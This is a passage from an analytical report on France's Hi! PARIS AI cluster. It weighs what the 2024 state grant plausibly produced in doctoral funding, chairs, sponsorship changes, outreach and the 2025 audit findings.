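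The grant also probably did not produce most of this work, because the Prime Minister approved the money only in November 2024, 13 months before IP Paris published the figures. A doctoral student who started in the autumn of 2025 would have had little time to publish.

In 2020, the founders wanted 150 doctoral students. Five years later, the center had funded 44, though the founders may have meant to include students with other funding. They also wanted 30 new professors within five years. IP Paris' annual report for 2025 lists 22 newly recruited faculty members, without a starting date. If the count began in 2020, the center fell about a quarter short of its goal.

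The same annual report lists 46 Hi! PARIS chairs, compared with 19 in December 2025. The larger figure probably includes fellowships, which are also individual research grants, since the center is unlikely to have created 27 full chairs in a few months. École nationale des ponts et chaussées also used "chairs" for fellowships in May 2026, when it announced three new holders in *Three researchers from the School within the 2026 Hi! PARIS Chairs cohort*. The center chose the three researchers through an open call, and their projects concern wildfire prediction, the use of generative models in planning problems, and the simulation of molecules.

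Hi! PARIS has also started a program for visiting researchers. Eleven professors from abroad were to work with its teams in 2026, according to École nationale des ponts et chaussées' *Three projects from the Hi! PARIS International Visiting Chairs program* (2026). The school was to host three of them, from the University of California, Berkeley, ETH Zurich and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

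The Visiting Chair program is one of the clearer changes since the award, and it fits the promise to attract foreign talent. But most of the visits are short. France Alumni's *The call for applications for the Hi! PARIS Visiting Chair program* describes three types: one stay of one or two months, four to six months spread over three years, and eight to ten months spread over four years. The source of funding is also unclear. Under the ANR's rules, the grant can cover visiting professors who stay for more than six months, so the center may have to pay for shorter visits from its travel budget or other funds.

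### Engineers, computing and start-ups

The center's engineers help researchers and start-ups with their code. In the annual report, Rapp described them as one of the things that set Hi! PARIS apart, but did not say how many there were. Without figures for 2024 and 2026, there is no way to check whether the team has doubled.

HEC Paris also promised to develop computing and data infrastructure with GENCI, the national agency for high-performance computing. The main improvement so far has been to the national Jean Zay supercomputer, which all the clusters can use. It grew from 37 to 126 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). According to the Cour des comptes, users asked for more than five times the available capacity even after the extension. The center has not reported what infrastructure it has added itself.

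The promise about 100 unicorns repeats a national goal from June 2022, when Macron called for 100 French unicorns across all sectors by 2030. HEC Paris promised only to "contribute" to that goal, and IP Paris left the number out of its own announcement. The Cour des comptes counted 16 French unicorns in 2025 that used AI in what they sold.

No public evidence appears to link a new unicorn to the cluster, but it is early to expect one because start-ups usually take several years to reach that valuation. In both 2024 and 2025, IP Paris reported "more than 120" start-ups in its incubators each year, a figure that covers every field and shows no increase.

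### Changes among the sponsors

Under its renewed sponsorship, Schneider Electric will fund a research chair on AI models that combine different kinds of data, such as text and sensor readings, to help manage energy systems. The subject is close to the company's business, but IP Paris said the work would be "fully open". L'Oréal and VINCI also renewed their sponsorships in 2025.

Two of the center's seven sponsors from 2024, Kering and Rexel, were missing when IP Paris listed the sponsors in December 2025. The list named L'Oréal, Capgemini, TotalEnergies, VINCI and Schneider Electric. The same five appear in VINCI's *Hi! PARIS*, an interview from around the same time, in which the center's scientific director, Gaël Richard, said their funding had created Hi! PARIS. This is inaccurate, because Kering and Rexel were among the first sponsors in 2020, and VINCI and Schneider Electric joined later.

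Kering, Rexel and the center do not seem to have explained the change. Rapp still named all seven companies in the 2025 annual report, but described them as companies that had placed their trust in the center, and said that many had renewed. Kering and Rexel may have let their agreements end, but this is only a guess.

Even if they did leave, their departure may not affect the grant. The Cour des comptes also omits them from its list of the cluster's co-financing companies, so the application may never have counted on their money to reach the 20% private share.

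In the 2025 annual report, Coulhon put private support for all of IP Paris' interdisciplinary centers since 2019 at €30 million. Hi! PARIS is one of seven such centers, and its cluster project alone needs at least €28 million from companies over five years. HEC Paris may have received other donations, and some of the new support can be in kind. Still, the center probably has to attract company support faster than it did before the award.

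### Schools, women and public debate

The center said it would look for talented secondary school pupils through a program called Hi! School, and bring more women into AI. It did not set a target for either. Neither the number of pupils in Hi! School nor the share of women in the center's programs appears to be public.

Some related work started before the award. Hi! PARIS held a debate on AI and gender diversity in science in February 2022. IP Paris also takes part in a three-year undergraduate program in data science, health and society, with a particular focus on girls and scholarship students. Its third group of students started in 2025, so the program also began before the award.

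Researchers in the center's Hi! PARIS Initiatives program write policy reports and organize events on the social effects of AI. Schneider Electric will have "an enhanced role" in the program under the renewed sponsorship, but IP Paris has not explained what that role is. The role matters because readers may expect an academic policy report to be independent of companies that sell or use AI.

The most visible event was "AI, Science and Society", two days of scientific talks before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. IP Paris organized them and counted more than 3,800 participants. A smaller follow-up with HEC Paris and Université PSL was scheduled for 9 February 2026 at the Collège de France, according to IP Paris' *AI in Paris* (2026).

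In July 2025, IP Paris and HEC Paris also signed an AI partnership, the "Entente CordIAle", with Université Paris-Saclay, Oxford and Cambridge. Coulhon cited the conference and the partnership as signs that the cluster project had raised IP Paris' profile. But in its December 2025 announcement, IP Paris credited Schneider Electric's support with strengthening the center's credibility, including for organizing the conference. The cluster project and Schneider's support may both have helped, along with the schools' existing reputation.

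### What the grant plausibly caused

The grant's clearest effect is on scholarships. IP Paris says students receive scholarships through the cluster project, particularly on a five-year track that combines a master's degree with a doctorate. IP Paris's central administration also grew. Baptiste Bourboulon, who runs the shared services, reported that spending rose from €22.6 million in 2024 to €29.3 million in 2025, and gave the cluster as one reason. The €6.7 million increase includes other projects, so it does not measure how much of the grant IP Paris spent.

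Recruitment is harder to attribute to a single funding source. Richard credited the corporate sponsors with enabling the center to hire well-known professors, while IP Paris' research leaders credited the cluster grant and another France 2030 program. They were probably describing different hires, but the figure of 22 new faculty members is not broken down by funding source.

Company sponsors already supported much of the center's teaching outside degree courses. They supply real cases for a two-week data boot camp and data for a yearly hackathon with 300 master's students. The 2025 summer school also received state money through a France 2030 grant with the reference ANR-22-CMAS-0002, according to Hi! PARIS's announcement. The reference suggests that the grant dates from 2022, two years before the cluster award, and came from a separate training program.

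The addition of schools to IP Paris complicates comparisons over time. École nationale des ponts et chaussées joined IP Paris in July 2024, and ENSTA Paris merged with ENSTA Bretagne, an engineering school in Brest, in January 2025. Both changes brought in students and researchers whom IP Paris had not counted before. IP Paris rose 99 places in the Shanghai ranking of universities, to 224th, but part of the rise may reflect its larger size. The ranking also covers all subjects, so it does not measure progress toward the government's goal of having three French institutions in the world's top 50 for AI.

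### The national audit and the 2026 review

In an assessment of the AI strategy published in November 2025, the Cour des comptes said it was too early to judge the clusters' lasting effects, but found some early successes. In its view, the new label gave all the main AI centers the same status and encouraged each to specialize in certain applications. It described the specialties of Hi! PARIS as economics, management and business, and engineering.

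The Cour also noted that France had risen from 13th to 5th in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. The clusters can have contributed little to this rise, since they had not yet received most of their money.

The Cour was also concerned about who would monitor the results. The roles of the ANR and Inria in tracking the projects' performance were not yet settled. Inria steers the cluster program for the state and is also a partner in Hi! PARIS, so it could end up helping to evaluate a project in which it takes part.

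In July 2026 Antoine Valentin, a member of the National Assembly, asked the government in a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, for the results of the strategy's first two phases, target by target. He quoted the Cour's finding that the state had barely acted on several priorities, including training, but that finding concerned the phase from 2018 to 2022, before the clusters existed. He also complained that the strategy had no national coordinator from July 2025 to March 2026. No government reply appears to be public.

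The ANR planned to measure the clusters' first results in 2026, using 2023 as the baseline for training. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published any results for Hi! PARIS or the other eight clusters.
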